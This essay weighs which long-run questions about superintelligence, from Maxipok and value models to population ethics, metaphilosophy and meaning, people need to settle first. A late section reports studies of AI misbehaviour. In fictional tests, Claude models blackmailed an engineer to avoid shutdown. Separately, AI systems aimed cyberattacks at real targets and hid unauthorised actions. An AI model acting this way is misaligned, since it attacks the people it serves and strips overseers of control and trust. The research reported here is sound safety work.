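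The last group of exceptions concerns the advice that AI gives. An AI can do exactly what its user intends and still be a poor adviser. It might flatter a president who wants to hear that he is right, or help him cling to office. Developers also have to decide what it should do if he gives an order that may violate the constitution it is supposed to obey. They have to settle these questions before they can ask a superintelligence for its opinion, because their decisions will shape that opinion.

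Good advice also has to reach decision-makers, and they have to listen to it. In 2025, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, civil servants in Britain and the United States who worked on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the best AI models available to the public. Leaders already choose human advisers partly for their loyalty, and may ignore a superintelligence that tells them something unwelcome. If only the heads of a few companies can consult the best systems, other people will struggle to hold those executives to account.

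The argument for waiting therefore fails as a general rule, but it still applies to large parts of most questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late, although they would like a few people to become experts in it. For other questions, people may need only a provisional answer soon:

| Question | Needed early | Can probably wait |
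|---|---|---|
| Who should own other star systems? | Whether to ban settlement for now | How to divide them |
| What do people owe digital minds? | Minimum rules for creating and using them | A full theory of consciousness |
| Who should benefit from superintelligence? | A binding promise to share, before anyone wins | How to spend the shares |
| How should AI advise the powerful? | Rules on flattery and on illegal orders | Most of the advice itself |

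The early part is usually smaller and easier to answer than the full question, and much of it is keeping options open, but it still isn't safe to leave until the last moment. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will match the best human AI researchers in 2027, a treaty that takes five years to negotiate may come too late, though a company could still rewrite its rules on flattery and illegal orders in a few weeks.

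## One decisive question or many

Even if people agreed on which questions can't wait, they would have to choose between putting most of their effort into one and dividing it among several. The right choice depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose the long-run outcome has five parts, such as whether AI obeys people, whether power stays shared and whether people treat digital minds well. Give each part a score from 0, for complete failure, to 1, for as good as possible. There are three simple ways to combine the scores:

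- *Sum*: each part adds its own share, so a part with a much larger share than the others dominates the total.
- *Product*: the scores multiply, so a score near 0 on any part ruins the whole.
- *Weakest link*: the whole is only as good as its worst part.

The table starts with four parts at 0.9 and one at 0.6, and gives every part an equal share of the sum.

| | Sum | Product | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
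| As things stand | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Raise the worst part to 1 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Raise one of the others to 1 instead | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

If the outcome depends only on the weakest part, improving any other part achieves nothing. Improving the weakest part helps only until another part becomes the weakest, and if two parts are tied for weakest, improving just one of them doesn't help.

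One part of a sum is decisive if it makes up a very large share of the total and still has room to improve. If a part made up 96% of the total and stood at 0.9 out of 1, perfecting it would add 0.096, while perfecting a part at the same level that made up 1% would add 0.001. But if the large part were already perfect, working on it would add nothing.

### The product model in numbers

Suppose that five independent issues each have an 80% chance of going well, and that failure on any of them makes the future worthless. (If parts can only succeed or fail completely, the product and the weakest link are the same.) The chance that all five go well is:

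0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

If any one of the five issues were certain to go well, the chance would rise to 41%. The gain is the same for each issue, so none is decisive.

If one issue has a 20% chance of going well and the other four have 95% each, the chance that all five go well is 16%. Settling the weak issue raises that to 81%, while settling one of the others raises it only to 17%. In the product model, a single question is decisive only when one issue is much less likely to go well than the rest.

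In general, ensuring that an issue goes well, when it had a chance p of doing so, multiplies the total by 1/p. In a product, getting any one issue wrong makes all the others worthless. People often give this as a reason to put one question first, but it is true of every issue, so it can't show that one matters more than another. Someone who thinks alignment is the decisive question also has to argue that it is much less likely to go well than the other issues.

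The 33% also depends on the issues being independent. Suppose instead that there is an 80% chance that leaders listen to good advice, and that all five issues go well if they do and fail if they don't. The chance that all five go well is then 80%. Settling one issue wouldn't raise that chance, because the other four would still fail if leaders ignored advice. Ensuring that leaders listen would raise it by 20 percentage points. A decisive question may therefore be missing from a list of issues because it is about their common cause.

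### Is the future really a product?

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that the value of the future is plausibly a product of many fairly independent factors. It starts with history. Since farming began, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. Today, the suffering of farmed animals may by itself outweigh most or all gains in human well-being over the last few centuries.

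A rich and peaceful civilisation could still make mistakes of this size, such as treating digital minds as property or letting whoever reaches the stars first claim them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such a future to the life of someone with good health, money and friends but severe depression. That person is one problem away from an excellent life, but may not be much better off than average.

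The toy model multiplies five scores, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, which is only about 7% of the 0.48 scored by a future at the 99.9th percentile.

The toy model shows what follows if the parts multiply, but it doesn't show that they do. The example of farmed animals fits a sum equally well, since a large negative term can outweigh the positive ones. To tell the models apart, we would need to know whether ending factory farming is worth more in a world where everything else is going well. If value is a sum, it is worth the same in any world. Moorhouse and MacAskill's better examples involve parts that can't replace each other. A future full of happy, free people might fall far short if they were all clones, and a civilisation that fills the galaxies has achieved almost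 nothing if its inhabitants' lives have almost no value.

The model would be wrong, or at least much less important, if failures were milder. If failing on an issue removed only 30% of the value, five issues with an 80% chance of success each would give an expected 73% of the maximum, and guaranteeing success on one would raise that to 78%. Value in different places might also add up, even if the issues within each place multiply. If a hundred civilisations settled different galaxies, and each had its own 33% chance of getting everything right, about a third of them would succeed, and the failures elsewhere needn't reduce the value of those successes.

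Moral views differ on this as well. On some, a modest but happy civilisation is already close to the best possible. On others, a trace of suffering spoils an otherwise excellent future, so the worst part largely determines the value of the whole. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitive. If they are right, many futures that seem wonderful would be worse, even if guaranteed, than a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction. Anyone who finds that absurd has some reason to doubt that a single flaw removes so much of a future's value.

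A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, pointed out that a product with very many factors also gives little reason to work on any one of them. If a hundred issues each have an independent 80% chance of going well, the chance that all do is about 2 in 10 billion, and guaranteeing one of them raises it only to about 2.5 in 10 billion. On this view, most of the value is in worlds where things tend to go right together, perhaps because people have become wiser and better at bargaining. The priority is then to protect those worlds from disasters such as a permanent dictatorship. The reply was that this may hold for a hundred factors but not for five.

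The number of factors also depends on how people divide up the questions. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses only two: the chance that humanity survives this century and the value of the future if it does. For illustration, he puts the chance of survival at 80% and the value of a surviving future at 10% of the best feasible one, so the future is worth 8% in expectation. Eliminating every risk to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. With a 99% chance of survival and a value of 1%, the second gain would be 9,801 times as large as the first.

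But nobody can perfect the future by answering one question. If that factor were itself a product of ten equal ones, each would be about 79%. Bringing one of them to 100% would raise the total from 8% to just over 10%, about as much as eliminating every risk to survival would. MacAskill claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly similar in priority, mainly because it is unclear how much anyone can do to improve futures in which humanity survives.

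### The case for concentrating

Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, tells people who want to benefit the world impartially to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He defines this as the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A permanent global tyranny could therefore count even if everyone survived.

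The rule makes most sense if nearly all futures are either very good or nearly worthless. Suppose the good ones are worth between 98 and 100 units and the bad ones between 0 and 2. Making every good future as good as possible would add at most 2 units, while raising the chance of a good future by 3 percentage points would add nearly 3.

Even then, Maxipok identifies a decisive goal, but there may be many questions about how to reach it. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving misaligned AI and a 99% chance of surviving each of four other dangers, which gives it a 77% chance overall. Solving the AI problem would raise this to 96%, while removing one of the other dangers would raise it only to 78%, so the question about AI is decisive. If the five dangers were equally large, someone could follow Maxipok and still have no single question to put first.

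Concentrating also makes sense when some questions matter much more than others. If one question is worth 1,000 units and ten others are worth 10 each, answering all ten does only a tenth as much good as answering the big one. Some work also achieves nothing until people have done enough of it. Suppose each question takes ten researcher-years to answer, and ten researchers have two years before a decision. If they all work on the same question at a time, they can answer two. If they split evenly among five, each question gets only four researcher-years and they answer none.

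A narrow goal can also be easier for rivals to agree on. The United States and China might agree not to do anything that could kill everyone long before they agree on what values should guide the future.

### Are futures all or nothing?

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject the assumption that nearly all futures are either very good or nearly worthless. They split the effect of an action into two parts:

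Change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript 0 means without the action, and 1 means with it. The first term is the gain from a lower risk of catastrophe, and the second is the gain from a better future if people avoid catastrophe.

Their example is a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the future is otherwise worth 100 units, the effect is:

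(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4

Maxipok recommends the world government, although it does more harm than good.

Bostrom suggests that many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible course, which would leave few futures in the middle. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might refuse to hear any argument that could change his mind. A more hopeful version of Bostrom's idea is that once people are rich enough to have everything they want for themselves, they will spend the rest on doing good. But they might instead want to collect galaxies or build endless temples to their god.

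Another defence of the assumption is that value has a ceiling low enough for almost any surviving civilisation to get close to it. MacAskill and Assadi object that suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems many times worse. Bad futures would then vary enormously in how bad they are. Even a tiny chance of the worst ones could make human survival bad in expectation, in which case Maxipok would also be the wrong rule.

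MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about a third possibility, that the best use of resources is more than a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. If so, a civilisation that didn't pursue it would achieve almost nothing by comparison. But different groups may control different parts of space. If those with 30% of the resources put them to the best use and nobody else does, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum. That share could be any percentage, and people might be able to increase it without preventing a catastrophe.

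This last argument seems the strongest, because it works even if the best use of resources is that much better. A defender of Maxipok could reply that if thousands of groups divided up space, the good and bad ones would average out to about the same total in most futures. Surviving until the division would then matter more than influencing any one group. This reply is weaker if only a few groups divide space, or if an earlier decision affects them all.

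Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it can't be true or false, and people should judge it by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. The paper tests the much stronger claim that, in the highest-stakes decisions, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. Cotton-Barratt doubts that Bostrom would have accepted the strong assumption this claim requires. He also thinks the paper doesn't show that its own suggestions would work better than Maxipok in practice.

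He finds a weaker assumption more plausible, namely that most things that could become locked in and predictably harm the long run would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. If so, they would be existential catastrophes themselves, and cases like the world government, where the loss is only 5%, would be rare.

This is a good defence of Maxipok, but it makes the rule much broader. If a bad treaty on space or the mistreatment of digital minds could be an existential catastrophe, people who follow Maxipok have to work on those questions as well as on alignment. They would still have one goal, but the rule would no longer support concentrating on one question.

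### The case for spreading effort

The first people to work on a question usually make the easiest progress. Suppose each grant halves an issue's remaining chance of failure, so that successive grants raise its chance of success from 80% to 90%, then 95%, then 97.5%. A funder has five grants to give, and there are five issues, all of which must go well.

| | All five grants to one issue | One grant to each issue |
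|---|---|---|
| Five issues at 80% | 41% | 59% |
| One issue at 20%, four at 95% | 79% | 54% |

The second row assumes that concentrated grants go to the weak issue. Concentrating is then better for the first four grants, which bring the weak issue to 95%, but the fifth does just as much good on any other issue. Work on a decisive question can therefore make it stop being decisive.

The funder also needs to know which issue is the weak one. If all five seem equally likely to be weak, giving every grant to one of them yields about a 30% chance of success on average, compared with 54% from giving one to each. Concentrating is better only when the funder is about 60% sure of having picked the weak issue. Few people should be that sure, given how much Gonzalez, Dai and Patel disagree about what matters most. Finding out which issue is weak would be valuable, since it could raise the funder's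 chance of success from 54% to 79%.

This is the portfolio argument. An investor usually spreads money to reduce risk, but in this example spreading effort also raises the expected result. The argument applies to everyone's combined work, so each person can still specialise. If a thousand people work on alignment and nobody works on digital minds, the next person might do more good by working on digital minds, even if alignment is the more important question.

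The answers to different questions can also interact. Suppose several companies are racing to build superintelligence, with a 60% chance that they avoid a disaster caused by haste and a 90% chance that power stays shared, so the chance that both go well is 54%. A single joint project might end the race and raise the first figure to 90%. But it would also put the technology in one place, which might lower the second to 60%. The chance that both go well would still be 54%, even though the joint project had mostly solved what looked like the bigger problem.

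Now suppose researchers find a way to halve the risk that anyone uses AI to seize power. This would raise the total from 54% to 72% with a joint project, but only to 57% with separate companies. How much the power question matters therefore depends on how people answer the racing question, so a fixed ranking of the two would be wrong in some cases.

### Whether superintelligence crowds out other questions

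Concentrating on one question may also lead to worse outcomes on the others. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They argue that treating superintelligence as inevitable makes it seem more urgent than democratic governance, environmental limits and corporate accountability. In their view, people then debate how to align it when citizens should be deciding what kinds of AI they want and who may build them.

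They also object to the arithmetic. If someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, the result outweighs any harm to people alive now. On their view, benefits elsewhere can't outweigh a right. None of the three models can represent this, because a right rules out some options before anyone adds or multiplies.

As evidence of displacement, Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, and a fellowship programme through which it placed someone with a US senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about long-term risks have money and influence, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to democracy or the environment, or that legislators did less about those problems as a result.

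Superintelligence is also harder to dismiss as mere speculation than it was in 2025, given Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027. But a forecast doesn't make an outcome inevitable, and they favour a pause, so they presumably think people can still choose.

Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously, and part of their objection is about which of those risks get attention. They describe a chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, governments lose the ability to coordinate, and humanity can no longer deal with threats to its existence. They think this route to collapse is about as plausible as one through misaligned AI, but admit they would need empirical research to show that others systematically neglect it.

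Part of the reply is that caring about the long run doesn't require people to ignore everything else. A month before the AlgorithmWatch paper, MacAskill wrote that long-term consequences are only one moral consideration, and that people also have special obligations to those alive now. Whether today's most powerful countries remain democratic is also a long-run question, which Forethought includes among the things that could shape the future indefinitely. The objection is therefore much stronger against someone who works only on preventing extinction than against someone who works on several long-run questions.

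The reply is less convincing about the environment. Loi and colleagues complain that MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* doesn't mention the damage AI's energy use could do. Even if AI helps to invent cheap fusion power, that power may arrive too late, and it wouldn't give water back to a town whose supply a data centre has used.

How much displacement matters depends on how uneven the issues are. Suppose five issues each have an 80% chance of going well, and people settle one but neglect the other four, which each fall to 75%. The chance that all five go well drops from 33% to 32%, so the work has made things slightly worse. If one issue instead starts at 20% and the others at 95%, settling the weak one raises that chance from 16% to 66%, even if the others each fall to 90%. Loi and colleagues would probably distrust these percentages, and they would have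 a point, since nobody has measured the chance that any of these issues will go well.

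## Questions about values and meaning

If one question does outweigh all the others, the obvious candidate is what is truly valuable. The best argument for putting it first has four premises:

1. Powerful AI will bring about whatever goals guide it, or guide the people who control it.
2. Those goals may last for a very long time.
3. Even slightly wrong goals would lose most of the value that the future could have.
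4. People will not agree on the right goals by default.

Therefore, unless people work out what is valuable, the future will probably lose most of its value. Each premise is plausible, but if each has an independent 75% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 32%.

The first premise fails if nobody's goals guide the future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers the possibility that evolutionary forces determine the outcome even if nearly everyone shares a moral view. Suppose ten companies would all like to treat their AIs well, but any company that spends money on this grows more slowly until a rival buys it. No company ends up treating its AIs well, although every founder wanted to. An enforceable agreement would have helped the founders, whereas a better theory of value would not.

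The second premise is easier to accept, because AI could keep early goals in force for centuries. But if later generations can amend a constitution, they can correct its authors' mistakes even if it lasts 10,000 years. Lasting goals are therefore a reason to answer the values question early only if people can't revise their first answer. If that is a risk, it may be easier to keep the goals open to revision than to find the right ones in time.

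### Fussy and easygoing views

Whether slightly wrong goals lose most of the future's value depends on the moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "fussy" if few likely futures come close to the best one, and "easygoing" if many do. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a mostly great future as one at least half as good as that. A view is fussy if fewer than about 1% of futures would be mostly great, assuming humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes.

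Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live in peace on a restored Earth or beyond it, all of them very happy and free to do almost anything harmless. An easygoing person would call this at least mostly great.

Population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes, offers several ways to disagree:

- On the *total view*, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's well-being.
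- On a *critical-level view*, only well-being above some positive level counts, and any shortfall below that level counts against the total.
- On a *variable-value view*, the value is some combination of total and average well-being. One simple version is the square root of the total times the average.

Suppose a planet can support 10 billion people with a well-being of 100 each, 100 billion with 40 each, or 1,000 billion with 5 each. Let the critical level be 10. The table gives the value of each population, counting people in billions.

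| | 10 billion at 100 | 100 billion at 40 | 1,000 billion at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Critical-level view | 900 | 3,000 | −5,000 |
| Variable-value view | 316 | 400 | 158 |

Planners who believe the total view would choose the largest population, which would make the planet worse than an empty one if the critical-level view is correct. Planners who choose the smallest population would lose 80% of the possible value if the total view is correct.

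The middle population achieves 80% of the maximum on the total view and is the best choice on the other two. So people can sometimes find an option that is mostly great on every view without knowing which view is true. But if the 100 billion people had a well-being of only 12 each, the middle population would achieve less than half of the maximum on all three views.

The length of lives matters too. A company might create digital beings that enjoy one short task before it shuts them down. On a critical-level view, a future full of these brief, happy lives could be worse than one with no lives at all, because each life may contain too little well-being to reach the critical level.

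On the total view, size is a further problem for common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that people could eventually affect 20 billion galaxies, so even a perfect civilisation filling the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible. They also think the very best uses of resources are far better than almost all others. Part of their evidence is a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence because it relies on memory and has little bearing on how much value a future civilisation could get from a star.

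Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views that put a ceiling on value are fussy as well, so adopting one would not usually avoid these conclusions. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that doubling it would almost double the difference it makes, which in practice is the same as having no ceiling.

If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, the result depends on how people combine good and bad. Suppose x units are worth x/(x + 1), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. Future A contains 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and future B contains 5 units of good and no bad.

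| | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the ceiling to good and bad separately | 10/11 − 1/2 ≈ 0.41 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
| Subtract the bad first, then apply the ceiling | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |

The first method is fussy because one star system's worth of suffering can prevent a civilisation that fills the universe from being mostly great. The second is easygoing, but it strangely implies that a future with a million galaxies of misery, a million galaxies of equal joy and one happy star system could count as mostly great.

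Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views occupy only a narrow part of the range of plausible views. But a narrow range can still be likely to contain the truth, so someone who is 70% confident in one easygoing view has no reason to abandon it just because there are many alternatives. Their analysis also leaves out views on which some futures can't be compared.

The importance of the values question therefore depends partly on its answer. If an easygoing view is correct, people may still do very well without ever answering the question. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who divides their confidence equally among three views. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future on one view and 0.8 on the other two. The average is about 0.53, which is just enough for it to count as mostly great.

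This average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this assumption. Around the 1920s, astronomers learned that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. If the views were averaged this way, that discovery would have cut the weight of the view without a ceiling to less than a billionth of what it had been, in any choice with effects of a known size. The methods they find more plausible give that view more weight, so an undecided person should be fussier than 0.53 suggests.

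### Agreement, trade and threats

Forethought's essay is mostly about the fourth premise. The hopeful view is that most people with power would discover what is good, given enough time and advice, and would then want to bring it about. Some readers of early drafts thought that even a global dictator would do so.

People already agree on a lot, but much of that agreement is about means. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support a new hospital. If they could design minds from scratch, one might create beings in uniform bliss, and the other might create beings with ambitious projects and what they need to complete them. People also haven't reflected much yet, so values that are close now may end up far apart after more reflection.

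Past moral progress is only limited evidence that the future will bring more of it. Many oppressed groups won rights by protesting and organising, but farmed animals can't do either, and developers could design digital minds that never complain.

Forethought also argues that people are unlikely to converge on one moral view, whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may seem so alien that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there are none, nothing would lead people with different starting points to the same view. Even two people who both want to maximise pleasure could disagree about which of countless possible experiences is best. This is a strong argument against near-universal agreement, but it leaves open whether a sizeable minority will find the right view and act on it.

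Such a minority might be enough if it can trade with the majority. Suppose 99% of people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia across the Milky Way, while the other 1% want as many happy lives as possible. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority gets every other galaxy, both groups get nearly everything they want.

Trade helps much less when both groups want every galaxy for different purposes. Under an equal split, each would get about half of what it wants. They can do better if they find a use that both value. For example, one group may want bliss and the other wisdom. If beings who are both blissful and wise are 80% as good as the ideal on each view, both groups would prefer filling all the galaxies with them to splitting the galaxies.

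The ability to bargain also makes threats possible. A man who cares nothing about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless someone who does care pays him. Whoever pays has fewer resources for doing good, and if nobody pays, he may carry out the threat. On views that give suffering extra weight, the harm from a few such threats could outweigh a great deal of good. Forethought admits it has not studied this problem in much depth, which makes its optimism about trade less secure.

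Trade can fail for other reasons too. A majority might ban something it doesn't value, even if a minority values it enormously. If only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will have the right values, and then nobody can bargain for those values.

The fourth premise is therefore probably true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. People might reach a good future without agreeing on what is good, though they would need institutions that allow trade, prevent threats and spread power widely. MacAskill once estimated that if humanity survives, the future would achieve less than 1% of its potential in expectation. Arguments like these led him to raise his estimate to nearly 10%, and then to settle on 5–10%.

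### Viatopia

If people can't agree on which future to aim for, they might still agree on what would help them reach a good one. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill defines viatopia as an intermediate stage at which society is heading for one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future will look like. He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but can see that a good education will keep more options open.

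MacAskill contrasts aiming for viatopia with designing an ideal society, which people have repeatedly done badly, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. The second approach is less helpful when many huge problems arrive at once. For example, it doesn't settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to give people time to become wiser. His provisional conditions for viatopia include a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to coordinate and trade, and a wide range of futures that people can still choose. He also wants public deliberation in which better arguments win over time.

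Wiblin, summarizing his interview with MacAskill, compares this to the US Constitutional Convention, which set up a way of making decisions and left many of them to later generations. But people who mean to settle only the process can still write their moral mistakes into it, as the convention did when it barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808.

Dai doubts that people can create the conditions that depend on reflection. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so it is unclear who would judge whether the better ones are winning. He thinks the vast majority lack both the raw ability and the philosophical tradition to improve their values through reflection. He also expects that AI will probably make this worse or not help enough. People also adopt moral positions partly to gain status, which few want to admit.

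Dai suspects that overcoming these problems would take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone accepted it. Universal agreement may not be necessary, since courts settle disputes among people who disagree about justice. But courts can correct some of their mistakes on appeal, and a civilisation that distributes the galaxies badly may be unable to undo it.

### Wei Dai on leaving values to AI

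A tempting solution is to build an obedient superintelligence and ask it what is valuable. Dai's case against doing so until people understand how to do philosophy well runs roughly as follows:

1. Important decisions about AI depend on philosophical questions, such as what is valuable and which beings are conscious.
2. People have no reliable way to check the answers. Philosophers who have read the same arguments often reach opposite conclusions.
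3. AI training works best with plenty of data or quick, cheap feedback, and philosophy has little of either. AI may therefore improve much faster at mathematics, coding and persuasion.
4. The AI could then give convincing but false answers, and people would not notice.

Making an AI obedient would not remove this danger. The AI might help a user build an elaborate defence of a bad idea, and it might give different answers to different people.

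AI could help by working through far more arguments than people can, but Dai points out that the number of arguments grows exponentially with the number of rounds of replies. If every argument has three possible replies, the tenth round alone contains about 59,000. Nobody knows how many rounds a problem needs, or which lines of argument people can safely ignore. If people let the AI choose which lines to ignore, they are trusting the AI's judgement, which is what they wanted to check.

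The third step is a forecast that people can reasonably doubt. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are consistent with it, because computers can check proofs, but those results don't show that AI will stay bad at philosophy. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog agrees that the difficulty of checking answers is the biggest obstacle, but thinks AI is reasonably likely to become good at philosophy.

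In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai describes two acquaintances who are also less worried. One expects the first advanced AI, if it is aligned, to make uploading human minds possible, and the uploads could then answer the philosophical questions. The other has an unpublished idea for making AI good at philosophy but is too busy to discuss it. Uploads might have much more time to think, but people would still need a way to tell whether the uploads were right.

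A commenter under the post objected that metaphilosophy is too broad, because thinking hard enough about any problem leads to it. The commenter also argued that people reason badly in long abstract chains when they don't get regular feedback from reality, and expected to learn more philosophy by building a company. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever clarified that way. The commenter answered that building a company had improved their decision-making and their understanding of their own values. Those are real benefits, but they don't show how building a company could help someone find out whether a digital mind matters morally.

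The objection about breadth is stronger, because "How should people do philosophy?" is too broad in much the same way as other master questions. Researchers could start with a narrower question, such as whether an AI gives the same moral advice to two users who hope for opposite answers. They could also plant errors in philosophical arguments and measure how often the AI finds them. An AI that failed these tests would be a poor adviser, though it could pass both and still be wrong about ethics.

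The same commenter suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there may be no correct preferences. Dai has considered this too and wishes more people would study it. Another commenter replied that this would make the work more important, because a smarter AI would then have no correct method to discover. People would have to decide which methods they endorse before handing the questions to an AI. This seems right, but it makes metaphilosophy partly a choice, and different groups may choose differently.

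Dai also argues that studying metaphilosophy is less likely to do harm than other work on AI. This claim is more plausible for research by people than for training AI to do philosophy. If nobody can reliably tell good philosophy from bad, such training could make the AI better at defending false conclusions.

People could also make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers. Forethought has discussed the risk that people will select against moral conclusions they find weird, and so lock in something mediocre. In 1700, many people would have rejected an AI that told them to abolish slavery. Checking an AI's answers against common sense gives some protection against bad philosophy, but it also makes moral progress harder.

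### Values that developers already write down

Developers are already deciding how their models should behave, though philosophers haven't settled these questions. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models on a "constitution", a document about how Claude should behave and why. But even a perfect constitution would achieve little if a model followed it only in situations that resembled its training.

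Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* by testing older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. One model misbehaved in 22% of the tests. After the researchers trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, it still misbehaved in 15%. Training it on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%.

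Training carried over better when the researchers used conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. The model then did as well on the tests as it did after training on a dataset 28 times as large that closely resembled the tests, and it did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The constitution seems to have mattered, because misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to follow the constitution more closely. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

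*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside AI models, is less encouraging. It reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems and have tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to see why they act as they do. The incidents show that current methods leave serious gaps, but they don't show which part of the training failed.

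These gaps weaken the first premise a little, because even developers who knew exactly what was valuable couldn't yet be sure of making an AI pursue it everywhere. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues also test only whether a model follows its constitution, so a model that had fully absorbed a constitution with a mistaken theory of value could get a perfect score.

### Meaning once AI does the work

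In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would make human life worthwhile if people lived in peace and abundance and AI did all the necessary work.

Losing paid jobs is only the first part of the problem, because technology could also remove much of the reason for unpaid activities such as exercise, study and raising children. People could still do these things, but they might no longer need to do them for the results. A drug might one day keep people as fit as daily running does, a change to the brain might teach them Greek overnight, and machines might be better than parents at many parts of raising a child.

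Bostrom offers several partial answers. Life could be extremely pleasant and full of rich experiences, and people could do things they value for their own sake. They could adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole without carrying it there. Culture and relationships can also create purposes that a machine can't fulfil, such as when a grandmother wants her grandson, rather than a better singer, to sing at her birthday.

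These answers seem to show that a life without necessary work need not be empty. They are less reassuring for people who want to be needed. A surgeon who takes up golf may enjoy it very much and still miss saving lives.

The argument that this question is foundational comes from theories of well-being. Some philosophers think only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, while others include goods such as knowledge and friendship. Today the two groups usually give similar advice. A civilisation that can design new beings might have to choose between "happiness machines" with no autonomy and people who lead rich but less blissful lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that either choice could lose almost all potential value if the other theory is correct. But this is the values question applied to everyone a civilisation creates.

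People already alive have much less need for a single answer. One person can join a monastery while her neighbour plays golf, and both can change their minds. Suppose 60% of people choose a way of life that suits them, and the rest can try again with the same chance of success. After two attempts, 84% will have found one. Suppose instead that a government imposed one way of life, with a 60% chance that it suited everyone and a 40% chance that it suited nobody.

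This works only if people have the means to experiment and still notice when something is missing. Someone who edits their own mind to be content with watching a blank wall will not look for anything better. So people may need early rules about irreversible changes to minds, especially children's minds, even if they leave the rest of the question until AI has taken over the work. The loss of purpose may be urgent for people who lose their jobs next year, but that alone doesn't make it decisive for the long-run outcome.

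### Scores on the six criteria

These ratings are rough judgements. They treat the value of lives that people design as part of the first question.

| | What is valuable? | What makes life worthwhile without necessary work? |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | High: it narrows the answers to questions about space, power and digital minds | Low: few other questions depend on it |
| Stakes | Very high on fussy views, lower on easygoing ones | Moderate, but high if one answer binds everyone |
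| Decision relevance | High for choices on which moral views conflict, low where one option is good on all of them | High for each person, low for most public decisions now |
| Persistence | Potentially very high | Low while people can change their minds |
| Urgency | Low for a full theory, high for how AI should handle moral disagreement | Low, except for irreversible changes to minds |
| Answerability | Low | Moderate: people can try different lives and compare them |

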